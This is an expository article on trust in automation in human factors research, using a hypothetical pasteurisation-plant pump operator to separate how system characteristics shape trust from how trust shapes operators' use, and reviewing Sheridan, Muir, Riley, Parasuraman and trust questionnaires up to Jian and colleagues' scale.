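# Trust in automation as a result of system characteristics and as a cause of operator use

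## Automation, trust and use: the terms and the two questions

Automation is technology that senses, selects information, decides or acts in place of a person. Examples include an autopilot, the controller that holds a chemical plant's temperatures steady, and the alarm on a hospital monitor. Most of these systems work alongside a person who can overrule them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have long asked why operators readily use some automation but leave other automation switched off.

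Much of their answer depends on trust, which has two roles. A system's characteristics, such as how often it fails, raise or lower the operator's trust, and that trust affects whether the operator uses the system. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) cites a single 1988 paper by the engineer Thomas Sheridan for both ideas. They are separate claims, though, and each needs its own evidence.

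### An operator and a pump

Engineers call overseeing automation of this kind supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and report a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

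In a hypothetical milk pasteurisation plant, an operator oversees a pump that pushes milk through a heater. The flow has to stay within limits because the milk does not get hot enough if it moves too fast and overheats if it moves too slowly. An automatic controller measures the flow and sets the pump's speed, but the operator can switch to manual and set the speed herself. Her plant is modelled on the one in Lee's (1992) laboratory study, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers.

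Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps. The pump operator plans the day's flow, instructs the controller by entering a target, then monitors the pump and makes small adjustments. If something goes wrong, she intervenes by switching to manual. Afterwards she learns from what happened, so that she can plan better next time.

Automation leaves its operator to watch that the system works and to take over when it does not. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that both tasks are harder than they look. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so an operator who has only watched the pump for a year may control it badly when she has to take over. Watching is also difficult, and Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information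 where very little happens. The pump operator therefore cannot check everything the controller does, and she may not know in detail how it works. Lee and See (2004), in their review *Trust in automation*, argue that trust matters most in this situation, where it guides people's use of automation that is too complex for them to understand completely.

Suppose the operator rates her trust in the controller as high one morning. That afternoon the controller runs the pump too fast for several minutes and spoils a batch. She then rates her trust much lower, and by the end of the shift she is running the pump by hand. What lowered her trust, and did the lower trust make her switch to manual control?

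We treat trust as an outcome when we ask what made the operator's trust fall. Possible causes lie in the system and her experience of it, such as the size of the fault, whether there had been others, and whether she could have seen it coming. If we ask instead whether the fall in trust made her switch to manual control, we are treating trust as a cause, and we have to consider other reasons for the switch. Plant rules may require manual control after any fault, she may have wanted the practice, or she may think she runs the pump better than the controller does.

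An experiment that introduces faults and collects only trust ratings can show how faults affect trust, but not whether trust affects use. If it instead records only when operators switch the automation on or off, it can show that faults change use but gives no evidence that trust is involved. Even when an experiment records both, the faults could have lowered trust and caused the switching independently.

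### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Distinguishing the two questions requires distinguishing three terms. Trustworthiness is the set of system properties that would justify trusting the system, in this case the pump controller. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, lists five such properties: statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness (the ability to cope with variations of the task), understandability, and how well the system signals what it will do next. He assigns two further attributes, familiarity and dependence, to the user's trust.

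Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help her achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. This is close to Lee and See's definition. She would have no need to trust the system if she knew exactly what it would do, or if she had nothing to lose.

Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the automation or acting on its output, though alarm research also uses the word in a narrower sense. Lee and See warn that it is a simplification to treat reliance as all or nothing, as the pump example might suggest, because much automation has many modes and people often rely on it by degrees.

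Lee and See collect differing definitions of trust, which treat it as an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the vulnerable state that results from acting. To sort them, they use a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Other factors, such as workload or lack of time, can affect whether trust leads to reliance, and defining trust as behaviour would attribute their effects to trust.

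Sheridan defines trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and unpredictability and still use the automation, and he would measure it by stated intention or by actual use. If actual use is the measure, an operator who leaves a pump on automatic trusts it by definition, so we can't ask whether trust was the reason. Yet in the same paper Sheridan insists on distinguishing the automation's measurable trustworthiness from the user's trust, which he says people often confuse.

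With the pump it is easy to see how each of the three can change while the other two stay where they were.

A system can become less trustworthy without any change in the operator's trust or use. If a sensor fault or a worn part makes the pump deliver less than it should, the controller raises the speed to compensate, and the displayed flow stays on target. The system is now closer to failure, but the operator has seen nothing unusual, so she trusts it and uses it as before. Bainbridge describes this hazard more generally, saying that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control.

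Hearsay can change an operator's trust in automation. For example, a colleague going off shift falsely tells an operator that a pump's controller has been unreliable all week. Her trust drops, but she leaves the pump on automatic because she has a problem elsewhere in the plant and no time to run it by hand. Lee and See report an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) in which false alarms tended to slow people's responses to warnings, and gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the slowing. What people had heard about the alarms therefore affected their responses, in addition to how the alarms performed. However, the experiment measured response time, so the change in trust is inferred.

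Reliance can also change without a change in trust or in the automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose night-shift operators switched the process to manual control unless managers were present. A manager's presence does not make the controller more reliable, and there is no obvious reason it would make operators trust the controller more. (Bainbridge describes the case in one sentence, reports no measure of trust, and uses it to discuss how important skill is to the people who have it.) Lee and See add more ordinary reasons for not using automation. Operators may trust it and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or the effort may outweigh the benefit. They may also take over temporarily to learn how the system behaves, knowingly accepting worse performance.

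### Misuse, disuse and self-confidence

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define use as an operator's voluntary activation or disengagement of automation, misuse as overreliance on it, and disuse as its neglect or underutilisation. The pump operator misuses the controller if she leaves it on after its flow sensor has failed. Disuse occurs if she runs the pump by hand when the controller would have held the flow more steadily.

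Misuse and disuse both describe behaviour relative to what the system can do, and neither term refers to the operator's state of mind. Lee and See connect them to trust through calibration, the match between how far a person trusts a system and what it can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it may lead to disuse. They are right to say "may", because *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* gives three causes of such failures, and trust seems relevant to only one. An operator may fail to recognise that she has a choice between automatic and manual control, misjudge how well one or the other would serve her, or judge both correctly and knowingly take the worse one. Mistaken trust could explain the misjudgement, but it has no obvious bearing on an operator who never realised that the pump had an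 automatic mode, or on one who knows the controller is better and runs the pump by hand anyway.

An operator who misjudges whether to use automation may be misjudging her own ability rather than the machine's. Her choice depends on both her trust in the automation and her self-confidence, which is her confidence in doing the task by hand. With moderate trust in the controller, she might reasonably choose manual control if she is very sure of herself and automatic control if she is not. Her self-confidence can be mistaken regardless of what the machine does. Lee and See cite work by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which the automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs, yet people still had more confidence in themselves. Anyone who recorded only their choices between automatic and manual control could easily have attributed a preference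 for manual to distrust of the machine.

### From system to trust to use, and back

System characteristics affect trust, and trust affects use. A variable that links a cause to an effect in this way is called a mediator. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a paper on automated driving, describes trust as a mediator between a system's properties and the user's decisions about who does what. For the pump, the claim is that a fault lowers the operator's trust and that her lower trust leads her to switch to manual control. Either link could hold without the other. System characteristics may also affect use directly, as when a rule requires manual control for the rest of the shift after any fault.

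Use also affects trust, because it gives the operator new experience of the system. The learning step in Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle is a version of this. Lee and See give the example of an automatic pump controller. Once an operator switches it to manual, she can no longer watch the automation work, so if a technician repairs it overnight, she sees nothing that would restore her trust. By contrast, when a display highlights possible targets, the user can compare the highlights with what she sees for herself, whether or not she acts on them. Trust can also keep growing despite occasional faults, because operators may monitor a highly trusted controller less often.

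This makes evidence harder to interpret. Suppose a survey of fifty pump operators finds that those who trust the controller more also use it more. Trust may have led them to use it, or long use may have shown them that it works. Some operators may also have better pumps, which could increase both their trust and their use.

The difference matters in practice when, for example, a manager finds that most of her operators run a good controller by hand. She could try to persuade them to trust it, which makes sense if they stay on manual because they distrust it. But if they do so to keep their skills up, or because the automatic mode takes ten minutes to set up, persuasion could raise their trust ratings without reducing the number of pumps on manual. She could instead pay for an even better controller. That will raise trust only if trust depends on how trustworthy the controller is, and operators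 who never turn it on, or who judge it by what they heard about the old one, may not notice the improvement. If the controller is in fact poor, and persuasion increases both trust and use, the manager will have replaced sensible caution with misuse.

Neither link can be assumed. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated trust with dependence, which means roughly what reliance means here, and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. On the other hand, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* looks at automation that a person can turn on or off, as with the pump. It reports that a small body of research suggests that trust combined with self-confidence affects the decision to use the automation, while the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not.

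These findings conflict less than they seem to. A correlation across people compares different operators, who vary in self-confidence, habits, and what they mean by seven out of ten on a rating scale. The question about the pump is about one operator before and after a fault. Her use of the automation could closely follow her trust in it even if the plant's most trusting operators did not use the automation most.

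## How theory papers of 1987 to 1997 gave trust two roles

Lee and See trace the idea that trust connects operators with machines back to Sheridan (1975) and to Sheridan and Hennessy's 1984 report. Both works drew an analogy with human relationships, suggesting that trust may mediate between people and automation just as it does between one person and another. The analogy suits supervisory control, since a manager cannot repeat all her staff's work, and how much she delegates and how closely she checks depend partly on how much she trusts them.

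"Mediate" may mean here only what it means in ordinary speech, that trust affects how two parties deal with each other. A more specific, causal claim is that a machine's failures affect trust, which in turn affects use. Sheridan discussed both links in 1988. In papers of 1987 and 1994, Bonnie Muir, a researcher at the University of Toronto, developed a theory of what produces trust. Victor Riley drew both links in a single diagram in 1989.

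### Sheridan's seven attributes

Sheridan's 1988 paper concerned military command and control systems, which are the computers, displays and communication links that commanders use to follow events and direct forces. In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a master's thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Daly (2002) reports that Sheridan examined how trust affects an operator's use of an automated aid when the opportunity arises. Sheridan also proposed seven attributes of trust, and in 2019 he returned to the list with somewhat different definitions.

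| Attribute | Meaning in 1988, according to Daly | Meaning in 2019, according to Sheridan | Belongs to (2019) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | The system works predictably and consistently | The automation makes few errors | Automation |
| Robustness | The system can perform, or promises to perform, in a variety of conditions | The automation can carry out variations of the task | Automation |
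| Familiarity | The person feels able to deal with a situation even when much of it is new | The user knows the automation from past experience | User |
| Understandability | The person can form a suitable mental model of the situation | The automation reveals how and why it is doing what it does | Automation |
| Explication of intention | The person does not have to work out hidden meanings from the system's behaviour | The automation communicates what it will do next | Automation |
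| Usefulness | The system responds in a way that creates something of value for its users | The automation does what is most important, for example in trading benefits against costs | Automation |
| Dependence | The operator is willing to depend on the machine | The user depends on the automation, compared with other ways of doing the task | User |

Sheridan's 1988 paper therefore contains both ideas, that trust affects use and that trust is related to characteristics such as reliability. But neither Daly nor Jian and colleagues report that he presented these as two roles of trust, or that he called trust an "outcome" in one and a "determinant" in the other. Based on their accounts, he can safely be credited only with putting the two ideas side by side.

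The list blurs the distinction because its items relate to trust in different ways. Reliability is a plausible cause of trust. Familiarity comes from spending time with a system. Dependence, meaning willingness to depend on the machine, is very close to reliance, which trust is supposed to cause. If a researcher asked operators about all seven attributes and added up the answers to measure trust, the total would probably predict who used the automation, but partly because the dependence question is a reworded question about use.

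In 2019 Sheridan divided the list between automation and user, which removes part of this difficulty. A plant engineer could then measure a pump controller's reliability from its records without asking operators what they think of it. Understandability changes the most. In Daly's account of the 1988 paper, it concerned the person's ability to form a mental model, whereas in 2019 it is the transparency of the machine. These can differ a lot, because a display that explains every step of a controller's logic may be clear to an engineer but useless to a trainee. Dependence is still on the list as an attribute of trust, so trust still overlaps with use.

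Sheridan does not rank the attributes, because he thinks their importance depends entirely on context. In one of his examples, a mechanism drops control rods into a nuclear reactor to stop the reaction. It has to act instantly and without an operator, so its statistical reliability is critical and nearly every other attribute is irrelevant. In another, the owner of an espresso machine struggles with badly written instructions, gives up and returns the machine to the shop, which Sheridan considers a failure of understandability.

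Both examples have an implication for trust that he does not discuss. The reactor's shutdown mechanism acts without an operator deciding at that moment to use it, so the operator's trust has no decision to influence. The owner of the espresso machine does decide whether to use it, but she can give it up without distrusting it. She may believe that it would make excellent coffee for anyone who could get it started. If so, a characteristic of the system has ended her use of it without first reducing her trust.

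### Muir's model of where trust comes from

In the 1987 paper *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids*, Muir wanted to know how to design decision aids, which are programs that recommend a diagnosis or an action, so that people would trust them and therefore use them appropriately. This aim links design to trust and trust to use, but her formal model covers only the sources of trust.

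*Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (Llinas, Drury and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, reviewed Muir's theory. According to the report, Muir found the usual psychological descriptions of trust imprecise and turned to the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1983 had defined trust as three expectations. People who trust expect the natural and moral order to persist, their partner to perform with technical competence, and their partner to meet fiduciary obligations, which are duties to act in someone else's interest. For instance, a patient who trusts her surgeon assumes that anaesthetics will work tomorrow as they do today, that the surgeon knows how to operate, and that he recommends the operation for her benefit rather than for the fee.

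Muir regarded technical competence as the centre of trust between people and computers. Barber had divided competence into expert knowledge, technical facility and everyday routine performance, and Llinas and colleagues suggest that one could sort decision aids in the same way. They note that when an aid knows more than its user, she has no basis for judging its competence and has to assume that it will act responsibly. An explanation feature may help, although the explanation could also be too advanced for her. They infer that the more an aid makes up for abilities its user lacks, the more it needs to communicate its intentions and its understanding of her goals. Sheridan's list includes "explication of intention" but does not itself give this reason for it.

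Barber's scheme describes what people expect but not how they come to expect it, so Muir used a study of trust between romantic partners by the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), who described three stages. Trust first rests on predictability, which a person can judge from the partner's behaviour. It then rests on dependability, as she draws conclusions about what the partner is like. Finally, it requires faith, because she cannot observe how the partner will behave in situations that have not yet arisen.

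Muir crossed the three expectations with the three stages, which produces nine combinations. For the pump controller in the pasteurisation plant, the operator's beliefs might look like this:

| Expectation | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistence of the natural and moral order | Slower milk has always come out hotter | The plant obeys stable physical laws | Those laws will still hold next year |
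| Technical competence | The controller has kept the flow on target all week | It is a well-designed controller | It will cope with a disturbance it has never met |
| Fiduciary responsibility | It has sounded an alarm whenever it could not hold the flow | Its designers put safe milk ahead of output | It will hand over in time in an emergency that nobody planned for |

Under these combinations, operators can trust the same machine for different reasons. A new operator who has watched the controller for one uneventful week has evidence that it is predictable but little basis for judging its design. An engineer who has read the design documents may think it dependable before she has seen it run. One unexpected pump movement could alarm the new operator without changing the engineer's opinion.

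Llinas and colleagues also give a form in which Muir's theory could be put to experimental use:

T = B₀ + B₁X₁ + B₂X₂ + B₃X₃ + B₄X₁X₂ + B₅X₁X₃ + B₆X₂X₃ + B₇X₁X₂X₃

T is trust, X₁ is persistence, X₂ is technical competence, X₃ is fiduciary responsibility, and the B's are parameters that a researcher would have to estimate from data. Each term with a single X is one expectation's separate contribution to trust. The terms that multiply X's together are interaction terms, which let the effect of one expectation depend on the level of another. For example, if perceived competence rises by one unit, trust changes by B₂ + B₄X₁ + B₆X₃ + B₇X₁X₃, so the effect of competence on trust can depend on both other expectations.

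A made-up example shows why it matters whether competence and responsibility are added or multiplied. Suppose an operator rates both a controller's competence and its responsibility at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose she then learns that the manufacturer tuned the controller to save energy at the expense of safe milk, and lowers her rating of its responsibility to 0.1. If trust is five times competence plus five times responsibility, it falls from 9 to 5. If trust is ten times the product of the two ratings, it falls from 8.1 to 0.9. The operator then has hardly any trust in a highly competent controller that serves somebody else's purposes, whereas with addition its competence makes up for much of the loss.

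Muir's theory allows for either pattern, depending on parameters that can only be estimated from data. According to Jian and colleagues, Muir and the psychologist Neville Moray later used an additive model with six components: predictability, dependability, faith, competence, responsibility and reliability. Sheridan argues that these mostly match his own attributes. He treats competence as nearly a synonym for robustness, and thinks that familiarity and knowledge of the automation's intent both support faith. He concedes that others could dispute the matches. Some are loose, since a controller can be very competent at its ordinary job and still not be robust, failing as soon as the task varies.

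Trust appears only on the left of Muir's equation, so the equation treats it purely as an outcome. An operator could have a trust of 8 and still run the pump by hand without contradicting the equation. The X's on the right are the operator's expectations, and Llinas and colleagues stress that perceived behaviour is what counts. When Muir and Moray tested the theory in a simulated plant in *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators based their trust ratings mainly on how competent they perceived the automation to be.

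The expectation of responsibility is the hardest to transfer from people to machines, because a machine such as a pump controller has no duties. One answer is to apply the expectation to the machine's designers. Llinas and colleagues remark that earlier work on trust in computers treated the computer as a "virtual person", since another human had created its software. They add that this work had not considered an enemy who gets into the system and corrupts its information. A corrupted aid could make irrational recommendations, perform its technical function badly, and at times respond as if it were acting in bad faith. It would violate all three of Barber's expectations even though its designers were both able and honest.

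### How trust should develop, and how far it should go

Llinas and colleagues take from Rempel and his co-authors the idea that early trust depends on consistent behaviour in similar conditions. No system is perfectly consistent, so the user has to judge how much variation is acceptable. But people tend to read too much into small samples, and therefore to underestimate how variable a system is. Suppose a controller fails on one morning in twenty, independently of the day before. The chance that a new operator sees no failure in her first five mornings is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent. She will probably finish the week thinking the controller is more reliable than it is.

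From this, Llinas and colleagues infer that people may, oddly, trust an aid more the less they know about it. They also reason that an aid should be easier to predict, and so easier to trust, if it has only a few possible outputs or works in a stable environment. After a failure, people may lose more trust in an aid than they should, because they tend to attribute failure to a lack of ability when the real cause is the difficulty of the problem.

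After an operator has used an aid for some time, her trust depends on how it has performed, particularly under risk or stress. An operator who overrides the aid in every emergency may therefore have no evidence of how it performs when her choice matters most, even after a thousand hours of using it in calm conditions.

Early trust can easily be too high, and a single failure can make it too low, so a designer should not simply aim for as much trust as possible. Muir recognised this in 1987 and recommended ways to calibrate users' trust.

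Llinas and colleagues make a related distinction between distrust and mistrust. An operator distrusts an aid when she thinks it is operating beyond the limits of its competence, and she may be right. Mistrust is trust at the wrong level, whether she distrusts a competent aid or trusts an incompetent one. They compare these errors to the two errors in statistical testing, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. The comparison implies a trade-off. For a given amount of evidence, an operator who demands a better record before she trusts any aid will trust fewer bad ones but also reject more good ones. How good a record she should demand depends partly on the risks and costs and on her own skill.

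Their report is less convincing about blind trust. They say it is not typical of people who work with decision aids, because these users know that the aid must be uncertain, or the system would not need a human. Yet in the next paragraph they mention experiments in which researchers planted errors in an aid's output, and operators still accepted the results and expressed high confidence in the aid. Knowing that an aid can be wrong evidently does not make people doubt it in a particular case.

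To say that badly calibrated trust leads to bad decisions about use, one also needs an account of how trust affects those decisions.

### Riley's model of reliance

Llinas and colleagues describe Riley's 1989 model as a network of factors joined by arrows, each of which stands for a hypothesised influence. Trust and self-confidence, among other factors, have arrows leading to reliance, which here means the probability that an operator will use the automation. Trust in turn depends on the machine's actual reliability and on duration, which Riley included because an operator's opinion of an aid becomes more stable with use.

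In simplified form, the arrows amount to two functions:

trust = g(machine reliability, duration of use)

reliance = f(trust, self-confidence, workload, risk)

Trust is the output of g and one of the inputs to f. Riley stated these two roles more clearly than the other theorists of the period, although with arrows rather than these functions. If g were correct but f barely changed with trust, the first link would hold without the second.

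According to Riley, a very self-confident operator would tend to do the work by hand, but workload and the level of risk alter that tendency. For example, a pump operator who is confident in her manual control and has moderate trust in the automatic controller might run the pump herself on a quiet shift. If three alarms then go off elsewhere in the plant, she might switch the pump to automatic because she cannot attend to everything. Only her workload has changed, not her trust or self-confidence, so a researcher would be wrong to infer from the switch that she had come to trust the controller more.

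The diagram separates workload from perceived workload, and risk from perceived risk. An operator may be busier than she realises, or may think a task dangerous when it is not, and she can base her decision only on what she perceives. Trust relates to a machine's reliability in roughly the way perceived risk relates to risk. Differences between operators could therefore arise at several points even if their machines were identical.

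Llinas and colleagues report the objection that the model suits groups better than individuals. An individual operator may follow a much simpler strategy that involves only a few of the factors. One might always use the automation when busy, and another might never use it after seeing it fail. If a researcher pooled their data, both workload and machine reliability would appear to influence use, although neither operator took both into account.

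Riley revised the model after running experiments. He replaced duration with fatigue and learning about the system's states, and he made learning a direct influence on trust. He drew solid arrows for relationships his data supported and dotted arrows for those that were still hypotheses.

The small body of more recent research described in *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* supports Riley on trust and self-confidence, but its result for accuracy is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliability affects use through trust. If greater accuracy raises trust, and greater trust raises use, then greater accuracy should raise use at least a little. The studies might not show this increase if people's trust depended only weakly on accuracy, if accuracy had some other effect that cancelled out the gain, or if the studies were too small to detect an indirect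 effect.

### Parasuraman and Riley on use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Riley and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman reviewed the theory and evidence on the whole subject in *Humans and Automation*. Their terms use, misuse and disuse describe what operators do. A fourth term, abuse, refers to designers automating functions, and managers installing the results, without due regard for the effects on human performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product, made up of whatever the designers did not automate.

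A dairy commits abuse in this sense if it automates every pump because the technology is available and leaves one operator to watch forty controllers, without considering whether anyone can do that. If she fails to notice a fault, an investigator might say she relied on the automation too much. An investigator who used the term "abuse" would look at the people who gave her the job. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

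Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose that one in every thousand readings is dangerous, and that an alarm detects 99 per cent of dangerous readings and wrongly goes off on 1 per cent of safe ones. In 100,000 readings, the alarm will catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and go off on 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Of the 1,098 alarms the operator hears, 91 per cent will be false.

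An operator who learns to ignore this alarm may distrust it, and her distrust would be reasonably well calibrated to the information a single alarm provides. Telling her to trust the alarm more would not solve the problem, which comes from the designer's choice of threshold. She might also have ignored the alarm for a reason unrelated to trust, such as having no time to check a thousand alarms.

In their review, Parasuraman and Riley describe trust as one of several influences on use, along with mental workload and risk. They cautioned that these factors interact, and that individuals differ so much that use is difficult to predict. Sheridan's 2019 paper cites them for the stronger claim that experiments have shown trust to play a major role in use, misuse, abuse and disuse. Including abuse is hard to justify, because an operator's trust might explain why she leaves a controller running but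 not why a manager bought it. If anyone's trust contributes to abuse, it is more likely to be the manager's.

### What theory alone can settle

Researchers can show from theory alone that a definition of trust already includes use, or that an argument about trust fails. For example, an operator's switch to automatic control does not establish that her trust has risen if a higher workload would also make her switch, as in Riley's model.

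Theory also yields testable predictions that do not follow simply from saying that trust matters. If machine reliability influences use only through trust, an improvement in a controller that operators don't notice should change neither their trust nor their use. If Muir's interaction between competence and responsibility is strong and positive, a demonstration of competence should do little to increase the trust of an operator who thinks the machine serves somebody else's interests.

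But the theories of this period don't specify how large any effect is. Muir's equation has eight parameters with unspecified values, and the arrows in Riley's diagram have no numbers. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) distinguishes descriptive models, which describe the character of human behaviour without quantitative output, from computational models, which researchers can run to get predictions. Riley's diagram, as he drew it, is descriptive, so it fits a plant where trust decides almost everything as well as one where trust makes a difference only on quiet shifts.

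Theory also cannot establish that trust in machines resembles trust in people. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna studied couples, who, unlike machines, have motives and can make promises. People might pass through the same stages with a pump controller, or they might start with faith in a new machine and consider its record only after it fails. Both sequences are reasonable, and Barber's and Muir's concepts allow either.

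Researchers also cannot observe trust directly. Wang and Pinto class it with workload, boredom and vigilance as a hidden state, which people understand in a general way but find difficult to define precisely or measure. They still consider such states useful in engineering models, but a state can be useful in a model without causing what operators do. For example, a measure labelled "trust" could predict very well who will switch to manual control even if it actually measured each operator's confidence in her own skill. To test either of Riley's two functions, researchers needed a measure of trust that did not depend on what operators did with the switch, and most obtained one by asking operators about their trust.

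## What trust questionnaires measure

The simplest way to measure trust without asking operators about it is to watch what they do. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) note in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* that researchers often use reliance as a stand-in for trust, but warn that without careful thought this measure may capture only reliance.

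Suppose an engineer defines an operator's trust as the share of each shift that she leaves the pump on automatic. After a fault, the share falls from 90 to 40 per cent. The engineer can fairly conclude that the fault reduced use. But he can't explain the reduction by saying that she trusted the controller less, because he has defined trust as use. This circularity arises if actual use is the measure of trust, as Sheridan allows.

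Dekarske and colleagues describe two driving studies, only one of which measured trust separately from use. Liu and colleagues (2021) let participants indicate that they wanted to take over the driving and treated this as a drop in trust, so their measure could not show trust and use changing separately. Desai and colleagues (2012) let people change how much a remote-controlled car did by itself, and also collected trust ratings. When the car became less reliable, people gave it less autonomy and rated their trust lower. Because this study measured both, it could have shown one changing without the other.

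A researcher might instead use one behaviour to measure trust and another to measure use. For example, she could count how often the operator looks at the flow display and test whether this predicts switching to manual. The measures of trust and use are then no longer the same by definition, but she needs evidence that looking depends on trust, because an operator with three alarms elsewhere in the plant will also look less.

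### Perceived trustworthiness and trust

An operator can report on a questionnaire that she trusts a controller and then switch it off. Questionnaires therefore avoid the circularity of inferring trust from use and then using trust to explain that use, but the answers may reflect something other than trust.

An operator's rating of a controller's reliability measures its perceived trustworthiness. Two operators might both believe that their controllers fail about once in 200 hours. One makes animal feed, where a spoiled batch costs her little, and the other makes infant formula. They would give the same reliability rating, but the second might be much less comfortable leaving the controller unsupervised.

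*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the available measures, sorts self-reports into perceptions of the automation (its ability, integrity and benevolence), propensity to trust, and the internal attitude of trust. People find it hard to estimate this attitude precisely, even in themselves. Many experimenters do not say which of these they intend to measure. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of experimental methods, found that protocols commonly lack a definition of trust, which makes the findings hard to interpret or compare.

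Mixing judgments of reliability with trust in a questionnaire makes it harder to study trust both as a result of system characteristics and as a cause of use. A lower reliability rating after a fault may show little more than that the operator noticed the fault. Muir and Moray's finding that trust ratings depended mainly on perceived competence is also less informative if their operators took the questions about trust and competence to be nearly the same. If reliability ratings predict use, people may simply be using what they think works, with no separate attitude involved.

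One remedy is to measure perceived trustworthiness with its own instrument, such as the System Trustworthiness Scale. *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* examines whether people interpret that scale the same way in two tasks. If "reliable" means "never crashes" to the people doing one task and "gives correct answers" to those doing the other, a difference in their average scores does not show which system they find more trustworthy.

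### Single ratings, and attitudes to automation in general

Researchers running plant simulations in the early 1990s used very short questionnaires. Lee and Moray (1992) had participants rate a simulated pasteurisation plant on four ten-point scales, one each for predictability, dependability, faith and trust. Muir and Moray used a similar set. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* adapts their items to a fully automated car. The items cover how far a person can predict the car's behaviour from moment to moment, count on it to do its job, expect it to cope with other states in future, and trust it. The first three items follow the stages of trust that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had described for couples.

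In Lee and Moray's data, the ratings of predictability and dependability mirrored the rating of trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* suggests this may be why many later researchers kept only the trust item. The ratings may have matched because trust rests on predictability and dependability, as Muir's theory implies, or because participants based all these ratings on one overall opinion of the plant.

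Dekarske and colleagues also question the instructions Lee and Moray gave. Lee and Moray told participants that they would "assess the plant's performance based on four criteria", one of which was trust. This wording may have led participants to tie their trust ratings to performance, which would make performance look like a stronger cause of trust than it is.

The advantage of a single item is that people can answer it again and again. In Dekarske and colleagues' own experiment, 80 people searched a grid for odd circles alongside a software agent. After each of 63 trials, they rated on nine-point scales how familiar they were with the agent's strategy, how reliable it was, and how much they trusted it. Because people use rating scales differently, the researchers rescaled each person's trust ratings:

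rescaled trust = (trust − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

Rescaling each person's trust ratings sets their lowest rating to 0 and their highest to 1. If one person's ratings run from 3 to 5 and another's from 6 to 9, a 4 from the first person becomes 0.5 and a 7 from the second becomes 0.33. This discards any real difference in how much the two people trust the agent, so the rescaled ratings suit only questions about changes within a person.

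The complacency-potential scale of Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) is less closely tied to any one machine. According to Jian and colleagues, it covers attitudes towards everyday automated devices such as cash machines. It is meant to measure a person's general potential for complacency, which roughly means checking automation too little because one assumes it works. A score from before an experiment might help explain why two operators treat identical pumps differently from the first day. The scale is not useful for tracking the effect of a fault, because a pump failure shouldn't change an operator's opinion of cash machines. An operator with a high score may also not behave complacently. For example, she may watch the pump closely if her supervisor is in the room.

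People's general attitudes to machines may also be a poor predictor of their trust in a particular system once they know it performs badly. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, used a different scale to measure people's general tendency to trust machines, then gave them a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app. This tendency correlated with trust in the system at 0.41 to 0.67 when the system was described as performing well, but at only −0.09 to 0.15 when it was described as performing badly.

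### How Jian and colleagues made their scale

Jian, Bisantz, Drury and Llinas objected that earlier researchers had based their questionnaire items on theories of trust without testing what people mean by the word. These earlier researchers had also assumed that distrust is the opposite of trust, and that trust in machines resembles trust in people. In a 1998 report, followed by a journal article in 2000, the team described an attempt to build a scale from data.

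The researchers first asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English to describe what they understood by trust and distrust between people, in automation, and in general. The students also rated 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. Their written descriptions supplied 38 more words. The researchers dropped words that at least four students had called unrelated in all three contexts, along with ambiguous words such as "assertion", which some students linked to trust and others to its opposite. They kept words from older questionnaires regardless of these rules, which is why "familiarity" remained. They report removing 60 words and keeping 96, but removing 60 from the total of 176 would leave 116.

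Next, 120 students rated on a seven-point scale how closely the remaining words were related to trust or distrust. The researchers divided the students into six groups, so that each student considered either trust or distrust in one of the three contexts. For each context, the researchers kept the ten words most positively related to trust and the ten most negatively related to it. Because the lists overlapped, this left 30 words, 15 of each kind.

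Another 30 people then rated the similarity of every pair of these 30 words, such as "love" and "sneaky". There were 435 pairs, and the task took one to two hours.

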